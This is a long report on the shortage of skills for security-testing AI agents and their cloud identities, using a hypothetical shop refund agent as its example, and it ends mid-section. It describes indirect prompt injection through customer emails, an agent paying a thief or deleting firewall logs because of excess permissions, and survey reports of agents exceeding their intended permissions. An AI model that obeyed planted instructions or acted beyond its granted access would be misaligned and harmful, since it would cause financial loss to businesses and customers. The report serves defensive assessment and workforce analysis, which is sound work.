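# The skill gap in security testing of AI agents, agentic workflows and their cloud identities

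## What agents, agentic workflows and cloud identities are, and what a security test examines

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, update records and move money. To do this, an agent needs accounts on the company's systems. Someone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to influence what it does with those accounts. Security testers try to find these weaknesses before an attacker does. They need to know how to attack ordinary software, how language models behave and how cloud platforms grant access. The skill gap is the difference between the testing skills that systems in use require and those available.

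The systems are new. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, reports that developers released 24 of the 30 prominent agents it covers, or gave them major new agent features, in 2024 and 2025.

An imaginary online shop has a support agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. During the day, it does this when an employee asks. Overnight, when nobody is at work, each new email starts it automatically. This design is ordinary. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, lists customer support, with tools that fetch order histories and issue refunds, as one of two especially promising uses of agents.

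### From instruction to action

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program gives it a list of tools and acts on its output. Suppose a customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund, and an employee tells the agent to deal with it.

1. The program sends the model the shop's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each tool, including the inputs the tool takes.
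2. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software run a function. This one names the function that fetches the email.
3. The program runs the function, adds the email to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
4. The model outputs a tool call for the order lookup, with the number 4417. The program queries the database and adds the answer: one lamp, £40, delivered on Monday.
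5. The model outputs a tool call for a £40 refund. The program passes it to the payment service, the money leaves the shop's account, and a confirmation joins the conversation.
6. The model outputs a short reply to the customer and no tool call. The loop ends, and the program emails the reply.

Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, who told a developer workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop".

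The division of labour in that loop matters to a tester. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Ordinary code handles the model's request for a refund, and a programmer can make that code reject any refund larger than the price of the order, whatever text the model produced. Some tools, including web search, instead run on Anthropic's servers, and the customer's program usually receives a record of the search only after it has happened.

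The customer's email enters the same conversation as the shop's instructions. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads.

### Chatbots, scripts and workflows

A chatbot without tools could have read the same complaint and drafted the same polite reply, but an employee would have had to look up the order and send the money. If the chatbot makes a mistake, the shop loses nothing unless a person acts on it. Product names don't reliably distinguish such chatbots from agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat window may now handle everything from answering questions to taking actions on websites, so users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real transaction.

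A fixed automation script also takes actions, but a programmer wrote every step in advance. The shop's script might read a web form, check that the delivery date lies within the 30-day limit and issue the refund. Nothing a customer types in the comments box can change that sequence of steps. An agent's steps depend on what it reads while it runs, and they can vary between runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote, warns that an agent may act differently even when two prompts look identical. A tester therefore learns less from seeing an agent refuse a fraudulent refund once than from seeing a script do so.

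How much freedom a system needs to count as an agent is a judgement call, and Staufer and colleagues do not settle the definition. Their index includes only systems that work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, change their surroundings and adapt to new tasks. The support agent makes three tool calls and changes a bank balance, but the index would exclude it as too specialised. That specialisation does little to reduce the security risk, because the agent's task is to pay people.

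An agentic workflow is a process of linked steps, at least one of which an AI agent carries out. (Anthropic uses "workflow" more narrowly, for systems in which prewritten code fixes the path and the model only fills in the steps.) The support agent works inside such a workflow overnight. An incoming email starts the workflow, a sorting step separates refund requests from general questions, the agent handles the refund requests, and an accounting step books the payments. Commercial products already work this way. Staufer and colleagues found that an event such as a new email can start six of the 30 agents they studied, with no human involved while the task runs.

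Testing each step of a workflow separately can miss faults in how the steps connect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the scenario of a system that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier, gives it broad access at start-up and never checks that access again. An attacker who takes over the scheduler can then reach sensitive account functions, and from there the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The refund agent may have no flaw of its own, but it is exposed because no barrier separates it from a component that does.

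### Accounts, roles, permissions and tokens

The shop's order database and payment service run on a cloud platform, which is a set of computers that another company rents out over the internet. Before a person or program can use them, an administrator at the shop creates an account, the record used to recognise that person or program. The administrator then gives the account permissions, each of which allows a kind of action on a resource, such as reading orders or issuing refunds. To save work, administrators can bundle permissions into roles, such as "support staff". A cloud identity is an account or role used to recognise a person or program on a cloud platform and determine what it may do. A cloud identity used by a program is called a non-human identity.

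To pay the refund in step 5 of the loop, the support agent needs a valid token as well as an account. Microsoft explains that on its platform, an agent that works on its own must authenticate (prove which account it is using), obtain access tokens and receive permissions before it can operate. A token is a digital credential that lets its holder use certain permissions, usually for a limited time. When the support agent's program starts up, it proves its identity to the platform's sign-in service and receives a token, which it attaches to every request it sends. The payment service checks the token but not whether the customer's lamp was really broken.

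Many tokens, known as bearer tokens, work for anyone who holds them. So do API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use with one another. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that neither proves who is calling. The article also says that people commonly give an agent their own login because it is quick. The shop's records would then show an employee issuing refunds, and nobody could tell whether the employee or the agent had done it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends a separate identity, with its own keys, for each agent. The accounts, roles, tokens and authorisation services through which agents act on cloud resources together make up an AI cloud identity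 system.

The support agent uses this system in two ways. During the day it works through delegation, using permissions passed on by the signed-in employee. Microsoft gives almost the same example, a support agent that reads the tickets its user may read. Overnight, when no employee is signed in, the agent uses its own identity, with permissions that an administrator approved beforehand. In its planning advice, Microsoft says that a delegated agent can usually reach the signed-in user's data, while an unattended agent usually has broad access across the organisation's whole area of the platform. The same program and model might therefore reach one employee's cases during the day and every customer's records overnight, so a tester who tries only the daytime mode would miss the agent's broader access.

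The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. An administrator can work out a script's permissions by reading its code, but no such list exists in advance for an agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from NIST, asks industry how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. A fair start for the support agent would be permission to read one mailbox, read orders and refund an existing order up to the price paid. Least privilege can reduce what an attacker could gain from this agent but cannot eliminate it, because the agent's job requires the power to pay out money.

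### What each kind of assessment asks

A security assessment is any structured examination of a system's security, from a document review to a simulated attack. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes testing, examination and interviews with staff. In testing, assessors exercise a system and compare its behaviour with what they expected, while in examination they read its documents, settings and logs. The distinction still holds for AI agents, although the guide is much older than they are. The shop can choose from several kinds of assessment, each suited to a different question.

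| Assessment | Question | In the case of the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does the system have weaknesses that are already on a list? | Is the server that runs the loop missing a software update? |
| Penetration test | Can an attacker break in, and how far would the attacker get? | Can a customer, by email alone, obtain a refund on someone else's order? |
| Red-team exercise | Could a realistic adversary damage the organisation's work, and would staff notice? | Could a group of fraudsters drain money for a month before the finance team reacts? |
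| Model safety evaluation | Does the model produce harmful output or have dangerous abilities? | Does the model, apart from the shop's tools and accounts, help with crimes when someone asks? |
| Compliance review | Does the organisation meet the requirements of a standard? | Did somebody approve the agent's access, and is there a record of it? |

A vulnerability scanner compares a system's responses with the signatures of known flaws. It is fast but produces many false alarms. Scarfone and colleagues stress that it finds weaknesses one at a time, while several minor ones may add up to a serious one. Suppose the shop's order lookup accepts any order number, including other people's, and its refund tool can pay into any bank account. A reviewer might dismiss either flaw alone, but together they let a stranger collect the refund for another customer's order.

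Testers look for such combinations in a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a defined system to find and report weaknesses. The work takes expertise and a lot of labour, and it can damage the systems involved. In the shop's case, a test could send out real money, which is a good reason to run it on a copy of the system.

A red-team exercise tests an organisation as well as its software. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* defines it as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. Such exercises are often covert, meaning that senior management has agreed to them but the IT staff do not know about them. Scarfone and colleagues caution that covert testers normally use the simplest weaknesses that get them in and do not try to list the rest, so a red team's report is not a full inventory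 of flaws. The Australian Cyber Security Centre uses the term more loosely when it recommends "red teaming" for agents, meaning exercises that look for loopholes and unintended behaviour in the agent and need not involve deceiving staff. An organisation that commissions a red team should ask which kind of exercise it will get.

Compliance reviews are the most common kind of assessment among companies that sell agents to businesses. Staufer and colleagues found that these companies define safety mostly through compliance and data security, and that certificates such as SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a service company's controls) and ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) are more common than published safety frameworks. A reviewer can complete a thorough compliance review without testing how the agent responds to a hostile email.

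### A safe model with too much access

Suppose the shop picks a model that scored well on its developer's safety evaluation and declines to help with weapons, fraud and malware. An engineer then gives the agent's overnight identity the administrator role on the order system, because the narrower role kept producing errors. The agent can now change the bank details on any customer's file. One night an email arrives, apparently from a regular customer, with a new account number and a request for a refund on last week's order. Support staff handle such requests every day and nothing in the email suggests fraud, so the agent updates the bank details and sends the refund to a thief.

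The safety evaluation was accurate, but it covered only the model, and the loss came from a model connected to tools, an identity and an open mailbox. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar scenario, in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. Models do not typically learn to refuse requests to tidy up files, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to do so even for a user outside the privileged IT group.

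A vulnerability scan would probably miss the shop's problem, since an administrator role is a legitimate setting and matches no known flaw. A compliance review might catch it if the reviewer compares the role with the task, but might miss it if the reviewer only looks for a signature on the approval form. The easiest way to find the excess permissions is to read the list of them. Scarfone and colleagues consider testing less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. But reading the list doesn't show whether a stranger with an email account can use the role. To find that out, someone has to attack the assembled agent in its overnight mode, with its actual permissions.

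The model's evaluation still has some value. A model that more often ignores planted instructions gives an attacker fewer chances, while the permissions determine how much harm each success can do to the shop. But published evaluations of whole agents are scarce. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and found safety documents specific to the agent, rather than just the underlying model, for only four. They found no published internal safety results for 25. They counted what developers disclose, and some developers may test more than they publish. Even a full report from the supplier, though, would describe the supplier's configuration. The shop set up the administrator role itself, so only a test of the shop's own system would include it.

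## What the skill gap is and how well it has been measured

To test its refund agent, the shop needs someone who can attack the agent as a thief would. The skill gap is the difference between the skills needed to test the systems in use and the skills available, so measuring it requires measuring both.

The skills a tester needs depend on the system. A tester of the refund agent has to plant an instruction in a customer's email, follow it through the model's tool calls and work out what a stranger could then do with the agent's overnight permissions. Testing a chatbot that only drafts replies requires much less skill. The gap can therefore widen even if no tester leaves or forgets anything. If the shop connects its chatbot to the payment service, an employee who was competent to test it before may not have the skills to test it now.

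Available competence means what an organisation's employees, and any outside testers it can call on, are able to do. Job titles are a poor guide to it. The gap for one organisation also differs from the gap across the market. An organisation can close its own gap by hiring a consultant, but if consultants are fully booked, another organisation goes without and the market's gap stays the same.

### Other reasons for an untested agent

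A company might employ one person who can test agents well but has six other systems waiting. That is a staff shortage, and a second person with the same skills would fix it. ISACA, an association of people who audit and secure IT systems, surveyed more than 3,800 respondents and reported that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled posts (*Cybersecurity staffing challenges persist with adaptability and soft skills in high demand*, 2025). These figures measure staff shortages and don't show what the people already in those teams can do.

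An organisation that knows which consultant it wants but cannot pay the fee has a budget problem, which is also common. In ISACA's 2026 survey of 1,800 people worldwide, 39% called their organisation's security function somewhat underfunded and another 16% called it significantly underfunded, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026).

Testers can also lack tools, such as a safe copy of the payment system, or they can lack authority. For example, a competent tester might find and report the agent's administrator role before launch, but the shop gains nothing from the test if the agent still goes live because nobody who read the report had the power to stop it.

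One way to tell these problems apart is to ask what would have made a useful test possible. If more staff, more money, a safe copy of the system or the authority to block the launch would have been enough, the team's problem was not a lack of skill. In practice, the problems affect one another. A team with six systems waiting to be tested has no time to learn about agents, and a bigger budget could pay for training as well as consultants.

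### Able testers whom nobody asks

A bank could have five penetration testers who all attacked AI agents for their previous employers, yet launch a dozen agents without asking the team to test any of them. By the definition above, the bank would have no skill gap even though all of its agents were untested, and training the team would not get them tested.

Now suppose the five testers are excellent at breaking into websites but have never attacked an agent. The bank then has a skill gap, but the gap still doesn't explain the missing tests, because nobody asked for any. It would start to matter once somebody did. A skills survey can therefore at best show that a gap exists, which is not evidence that the gap causes missing tests.

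Many of the managers who never ask probably don't know what an agent can do with a hostile email. But a definition that counted their ignorance as a lack of skill would turn almost any bad decision about security into a skill gap. It would also hide the fact that the remedies differ, since a manager needs a briefing or a rule that requires a test before launch, whereas a tester needs practice at attacking agents.

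*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports from the same 2026 ISACA survey that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI-related security incident and that only 3% had mature written procedures for one. The missing rehearsals, like the bank's missing tests, are not necessarily evidence of a skill gap, because the staff may not know how to run one or nobody may have scheduled it.

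### What security staff report about their teams

The largest survey on the subject comes from ISC2, a non-profit membership organisation that awards security certificates and so stands to benefit when employers worry about skills. In July and August 2025, ISC2 (2025) surveyed online 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces. Of these, 34% were in the United States and 21% worked for organisations with 20,000 or more employees.

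In a random sample of that size, chance would shift a percentage by less than one point in either direction. But ISC2 does not explain how it recruited its respondents, and a large sample can still be unrepresentative. The job titles listed in its appendix cover about three-quarters of the sample and do not include penetration tester, though some testers may be in the remaining quarter. Most of the answers come from engineers, managers, analysts and consultants describing their teams.

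Of these respondents, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs (23% had at least one critical need and 36% had significant ones), up from 44% in 2024. Only 5% thought their team had no skills needs. The share who said they had the right number of people rose from 30% to 34% over the same period. In response, ISC2 dropped its best-known statistic, the "workforce gap", which was the number of professionals that organisations said they required minus the number at work. That was an estimate of headcount, so dropping it makes the reporting slightly clearer.

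A rise of 15 points in a year is large, but the survey cannot show why it happened, because nobody checked what any team could do in either year. The gap may have widened, either because teams became less able to do their work or because the work became harder. Or respondents may simply have heard more about AI and felt less prepared.

Respondents most often said their teams needed AI skills (41%), followed by cloud security (36%), risk assessment (29%) and application security (28%). The refund agent involves at least three of these, so the list fits the kind of work that agents create. But each item covers a whole field, so a team that needs help choosing an AI product and a team that cannot test its own agent could both have ticked "AI".

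ISC2 reports that 35% of respondents "focused on cloud skills" named identity and access management, the work of controlling who or what may use each system, as a key skill. It ranked behind cloud architecture (50%), platform security (41%) and configuration (38%). If the cloud-focused respondents are the 36% who named cloud security as a need, those who named identity skills make up about 13% of the whole sample. The figure covers every kind of access, including ordinary employee logins, and building controls as well as attacking them, so it does not show how many teams could test an AI cloud identity system.

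ISC2 also asked why teams lacked skills. The most common answers were that the organisation could not find people with the right skills (30%) and that it had no budget to hire enough people (29%). The first answer is ambiguous, because an employer that offers too little money may also find nobody. A further 10% could find suitable people but not afford them. The answer closest to the situation of a company that rushes to release an agent, given by 21%, was that the IT department had adopted new technology before the organisation could obtain the skills to secure it. A quarter of respondents said they lacked the time or resources to train staff, which ISC2 counts as a consequence of the skills shortage, although it could also be a cause.

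ISC2 (2026) released a successor to the study on 9 December 2026. The 2025 answers are best treated as a baseline, and a fairly old one for such a new technology.

### What employers ask for

Job adverts avoid one weakness of surveys because employers write them to fill posts, not to answer researchers. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies including Google, IBM, Microsoft and the job site Indeed, analysed two years of adverts for Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, 28.5% of cybersecurity adverts in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2% in the same months a year earlier. The total number of cybersecurity adverts grew by 9.5% over that year, so the number asking for AI skills must have risen about 2.2-fold.

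The analysts got these percentages by searching the adverts for keywords, so an advert for an analyst who will summarise alerts with a chatbot can count as much as one for a specialist who will break into agents. Adverts also measure only demand, and don't show whether the employer found someone, whether the new employee could do the job, or whether the job needed the skill. A company that trains its existing testers, or buys tests from a consultancy, may never advertise.

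Pay offers some evidence that employers want the AI skills they list in adverts. In the United States, the median advertised salary was 14.9% higher in cybersecurity adverts that required AI skills than in all cybersecurity adverts. But this comparison is unadjusted, and some of the difference may reflect seniority. Adverts with senior job titles grew by 65% in the latest half-year, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%.

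The same report includes a survey of employers. In May 2026 Cisco, which sells security products and runs training programmes, asked 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets to choose up to three competences that were hardest to find in entry-level candidates. 49% chose hands-on experience with AI agents, 48% technical depth in cybersecurity and 45% human skills such as communication. The Consortium sensibly treats the three as a cluster and not as a ranking. Technical depth deserves as much attention as experience with agents, because a candidate who has used agents every day but cannot explain how a token works would be little help in testing the shop's overnight identity.

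ISACA's respondents described recent graduates similarly. Incident response was the skill they most often found lacking (47%), Information Age reports, and identity and access management was also hard to find. Both surveys describe people at the start of their careers. Companies would not normally send a new graduate to test a payment agent alone, so these answers are more relevant to the future supply of testers than to the present one.

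### Using AI and testing it

"AI skills" can mean the ability to use AI in security work or the ability to test the security of AI systems. An analyst may use a model to sort a thousand security alerts and notice when it has sorted one wrongly. A tester may try to make the same system hide a real attack by planting text in the logs it reads. Both need to know how models go wrong, but the tester also has to think like an attacker, trace the tool calls and work out which permissions the system has.

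Another ISC2 survey (2026) illustrates the analyst's ability to catch a model's mistakes. It covered 856 security professionals who used AI at work in May 2026. Over the previous year, 63% had spent more time checking AI outputs, and 89% said that AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisation. This checking gives them plenty of practice at catching mistakes, but the survey did not cover whether they could cause them on purpose.

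Some of the larger studies covered specific skills, so their results can be sorted by purpose. The percentages overlap because one person or advert could name several skills.

| Question or group of adverts | Using AI or building with it | Securing or testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI skills that security professionals need, ISC2 | Using AI in threat detection and response, 42%; in threat modelling and risk assessment, 39% | Defending AI models from attack, 35%; securing AI integrations, 31% |
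| What respondents were doing to develop AI skills, ISC2 | Gaining general AI knowledge, 48%; proposing new business uses of AI, 25% | Studying the vulnerabilities of AI products, 35%; learning to audit AI systems, 22% |
| Skills in adverts that mention agents, Cisco | Prompt and context engineering, 46%; coordinating agents, 38% | Security of AI models, 42%; AI red-teaming, 27% |

Much of the right-hand column concerns defence. Someone who can restrict an agent's permissions has some of the knowledge needed to attack the agent, but may never have tried. Only auditing and red-teaming are clearly forms of assessment, and they have the lowest percentages in their rows. The 27% for red-teaming is a share of only those cybersecurity adverts that mention agents. The Consortium doesn't say how many of these there were, so nobody can convert the percentage into a number of jobs.

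Other surveys don't separate the two abilities. Information Age cites one by Barracuda, a security vendor, in which around half of senior IT leaders named "AI security and governance" among their main capability gaps. That label covers everything from writing a policy on chatbots to attacking an agent. ISACA's list of skills that graduates lack includes "LLM SecOps", which a respondent could take to mean protecting large language models (LLMs) or using them to protect something else.

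The vocabulary may be loose because the jobs are still taking shape. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2 launched a coalition in October 2026 to map future careers in AI security. Until employers agree on what an agent tester does, respondents who say they lack one may have different roles in mind.

### From opinions to a measurement

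Self-reports show which skills worry security staff, roughly how those worries change, and where managers may spend money. But they can overstate or understate the gap in testing competence. A manager who wants a larger budget has a reason to call a need critical, while a website tester who has never seen an agent follow instructions planted in an email may think their existing skills are enough. It isn't clear which error is larger.

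ISC2, ISACA and the Consortium broadly agree that employers want more AI skill than they can easily find. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three use "AI" loosely and have something to gain. ISC2 and ISACA award certificates, and Cisco has pledged to train 25 million people by 2030. They may still be right, and ISACA has also reported a finding that runs against its own interest. Only 34% of its respondents treated formal credentials as a key factor in hiring, down from 38% in 2024. The surveys make it likely that many security teams lack some AI-related skill, but they don't show how many teams could test an agent competently.

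None of these studies had testers look for weaknesses in an agent. To measure the skill gap directly, researchers would plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of a realistic system, such as the shop's. These might include an order lookup that accepts other customers' numbers or an overnight role with too many permissions. Testers would get the same accounts, documents and number of days. The researchers would count the weaknesses each tester found, the false alarms, and the cases in which a tester traced a planted email all the way to a payment. Because an agent can behave differently from one run to the next, each tester would have to show how often an attack worked.

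The researchers would have to recruit testers for the exercise from ordinary security teams and consultancies, because volunteers from a hacking competition would probably do better than the people a typical retailer can call on. They would also need to set a pass mark in advance, based on what the system requires, because ranking the testers would not by itself show a gap.

Parts of this already exist. The Consortium recommends cyber ranges (simulated networks in which people practise attack and defence) and competitions as ways for candidates to show employers evidence of their competence. It also points educators to the NICE framework, a US catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity work. The framework has an area for AI security and could help researchers set the pass mark. The results would date quickly. If a tester finds eight of ten weaknesses in an agent that reads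 email, that is much weaker evidence of how well they would test one that also controls a web browser.

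## Why organisations deploy agents before assessing them

The usual case for training more people to test agents has four steps:

1. Organisations already use AI agents widely.
2. Many organisations have not properly assessed the agents they use.
3. They have not done so because they lack skilled testers.
4. Training more testers would therefore close the gap.

The evidence is good for step 1 and reasonable for step 2. Step 3 has very little direct evidence, and several other explanations fit the same facts. If step 3 is only partly true, training alone will not achieve the result claimed in step 4.

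### How widely organisations use agents

Survey estimates of agentic AI adoption differ widely. The Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), sponsored by the software company OpenText, covers 1,878 IT and security practitioners surveyed in November 2025. Of these, 38% said their organisation had adopted agentic AI, 15% fully and 23% partially. The *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) from Check Point, which sells security products, puts the figure at 64%. The survey behind it reached 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals in early 2026, according to the news site TechInformed.

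Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey asked. Check Point's 64% includes pilots, and a pilot may be one engineer trying out an agent on copied data. Ponemon asked about adoption, which suggests more established use. It also excluded people whose employers had no plans to use AI, so its 38% is probably too high for organisations in general. Only about 3% of the people it approached ended up in the sample.

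Respondents also seem to disagree about what an agent is. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 for *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. In the survey, 43% of organisations reported that more than half of their employees use agents regularly. Only 20% of Ponemon's adopters reported the same, although adopters ought to report more use than the average organisation.

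Step 1 still holds despite these doubts, because even the lowest estimate implies a great many agents to test. Check Point reported that 12% of organisations had given agents privileged access to core systems, as the shop did when it gave its overnight agent the administrator role. This is one of Check Point's smaller numbers, but it may matter most to a tester.

### How much assessment takes place

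According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The 64% is made up of the 40% of organisations that review their tools periodically and the 24% that assess them only once. Roughly a third of all organisations have no process.

The question was about AI tools in general, so a company that assesses its chatbots but has never assessed its refund agent could be counted in the 64%. A "process" may also be a questionnaire that the supplier fills in. Check Point's survey, which came closer to measuring testing, found that 56% of organisations either had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc, TechInformed reports. The two results are compatible, since a company can assess a tool on paper without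 attacking it. But the 56% combines two groups whose positions are quite different.

Organisations undertest other systems as well as agents. Synack's *95% of Enterprises Prioritize Pentesting* (2026) presents research with the analyst firm Omdia in which 95% of organisations ranked penetration testing as a top priority but tested only 32% of their attack surface on average. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take something from it. Synack sells penetration tests, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large gap. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because a company can only estimate the size of an attack surface it has not fully mapped. Still, if companies leave most of their systems untested, we can expect some agents to go untested without any reason specific to agents.

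Another Cloud Security Alliance survey gives stronger support for step 2. It drew 418 responses in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The title overstates this slightly, because an agent is no longer unknown once it has been discovered. But a security team cannot test an agent it doesn't know about, so most of these organisations ran at least one agent for a while without a test by their own security staff. Yet 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of the sample had this confidence and had also discovered unknown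 agents in the past year.

In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations reported that an agent had exceeded its intended permissions, and only 8% of respondents said this never happened. If both figures come from the same question, 39% neither reported a violation nor ruled one out. Many of them may have been unable to tell, as only 16% of respondents were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents. Zenity's chief executive nonetheless described violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, which counts the 39% as if they had all reported one. Even the 53% is only indirect evidence about testing, because a company may have tested an agent well and then given it a new role, or may have known about the excess permissions and left them in place.

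### What a developer's silence proves

Staufer and colleagues' index is about the companies that make agents. It has no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. These gaps do not establish that most of the agents went untested, because Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no experiments of their own. They wrote "None found" where they could find nothing public, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something did not exist. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

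Companies can test their agents and leave almost no public record of it. In one case study, HubSpot, which sells business software, had PacketLabs carry out a penetration test of its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Eighteen of the 30 agents also have bug bounties or other schemes for outsiders to report flaws, but most of their findings may never become public.

A developer can have decent reasons to keep a test report private. The report may describe weaknesses that engineers have not yet fixed, or the developer may show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. But a developer with a good result would probably want to publicise it, so silence is some evidence, though perhaps weak, that the developer did not test. Suppose half of all developers test their agents, and 80% of those who test publish nothing. Out of 100 developers, 40 would be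 silent after testing and 50 would be silent because they had not tested. Learning that a developer is silent would lower the chance that it had tested from 50% to 44%.

Developers evidently know how to measure agents and publish the results when they want to. Nine of the 30 agents have published capability scores, such as how well they operate a computer, but often no published safety evaluation. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's project website.

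An organisation that buys an agent but cannot see a test report has to rely on the supplier's word or test the agent itself.

### Whether a lack of testers is the reason

The direct way to check step 3 would be to ask organisations why they launched a particular agent without testing it. Ponemon's long questionnaire does not include that question. The nearest one went to the 19% of respondents whose organisations had no plans to adopt agentic AI, who could choose two reasons:

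| Reason for not adopting agentic AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Lack of proper risk and security controls | 43% |
| Complex system integration | 38% |
| Data quality issues | 33% |
| High costs | 32% |
| Unclear business value | 28% |
| Lack of in-house expertise | 26% |

Lack of expertise ranks last among the reasons for not using agents, but this is weak evidence against step 3 because these organisations have no agents to test. A company that avoids agents because it lacks expertise has responded sensibly to its skill gap, so little can be inferred from the answers about companies that went ahead. A lack of controls can also result from having nobody who knows how to build them. Among organisations with no plans for generative AI, by contrast, lack of expertise was the most common reason, at 55%.

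Ponemon also asked the 21% of respondents with the most mature AI programmes about obstacles to deploying AI-based security technologies. Half of those who answered said the technologies required too much staff, 46% cited budget and 44% cited time, while 26% said they could not recruit people with experience of AI. These answers suggest that money and workload were bigger obstacles than skill for this group, but organisations with less mature programmes could well have more trouble with skills.

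Some evidence does support step 3. Among ISC2's respondents, 21% said their IT departments had adopted technology before their organisations had the skills to secure it. The World Economic Forum reports that 54% of organisations named insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for cybersecurity, but this does not show whether they could test an agent.

The timing of the World Economic Forum's results counts somewhat against step 3. Organisations can hardly have trained enough testers in one year to explain a rise from 37% to 64%, and more of ISC2's respondents reported serious skills needs over roughly the same period. If a lack of skill had been the main obstacle, assessment processes should not have spread so fast. Managers' attention looks like a better explanation. This inference applies to assessments of any kind, though, and a company can introduce a questionnaire much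 faster than it can learn to attack an agent.

### Pressure to launch and losses that others bear

Competition could leave agents untested even if every company had an excellent tester. If the shop's rivals already pay refunds within minutes, the shop loses customers each week it waits to launch its agent, and the manager can see this in the sales figures. But nobody gets credit when a test prevents a theft, because the theft might not have happened anyway. The manager therefore has a reason to launch before the test is finished, or to keep the test too short to find much.

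Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) offers some evidence that pressure leads organisations to deploy AI before assessing it. Of 3,700 business and IT decision makers, 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns, and one in seven described the concerns as extreme. Rachel Jin, who runs the company's AI security business, concludes that organisations know about the risk but lack "the conditions to manage it". Respondents with concerns had at least noticed that there was something to check, but they may not have given in to the pressure. The missing conditions could also include skilled staff. Trend Micro sells products for managing AI risk.

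Competition is more likely to make an organisation skip testing when others bear much of the loss from a flaw. Suppose that testing the refund agent would cost the shop £12,000, including the savings lost by waiting. There is a one-in-ten chance that the agent has a flaw that the test would find and that thieves would otherwise exploit, causing a total loss of £200,000. The test is then worth an average of £20,000 to everyone affected. But if three-quarters of the loss falls on customers whose details leak, the test is worth only £5,000 to the shop. The shop would therefore save money on average by skipping the test, even if plenty of testers were available.

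The Token Security survey gives a rough idea of who bears such losses. When reporting incidents involving agents, 61% of respondents mentioned data exposure, 43% disruption to operations and 35% financial losses. When personal data leak, customers may bear much of the harm. But no respondent said that an incident had no material effect on the business, so companies bear some of the harm too. The survey did not measure how much.

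### Who is supposed to run the test

A business that sets up a HubSpot agent combines a model from OpenAI, a platform from HubSpot and its own instructions and data. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product of the platform and the customer. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. OpenAI can test its model thoroughly and HubSpot can test its software, which can reasonably reassure the customer. But even if all three companies employ competent testers, it's possible that none of them has tested the deployed agent by attacking it.

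Responsibility can be just as unclear inside one company. In Check Point's survey, 44% of respondents said the security team or its chief was primarily accountable for AI security risk, 40% named a cross-departmental committee and 36% named the head of IT. These shares total 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one. In the Zenity survey, only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. If an agent has no owner, nobody is responsible for requesting a test or fixing what a tester finds.

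Split responsibility is a weaker explanation for deploying an agent before assessing it when the same company builds and runs the agent. Even a company that buys its agent can send hostile emails to its own copy, if the contract allows it, and check whether they cause money to leave the account without needing to see inside the model.

### Agents that nobody listed, and agents that changed

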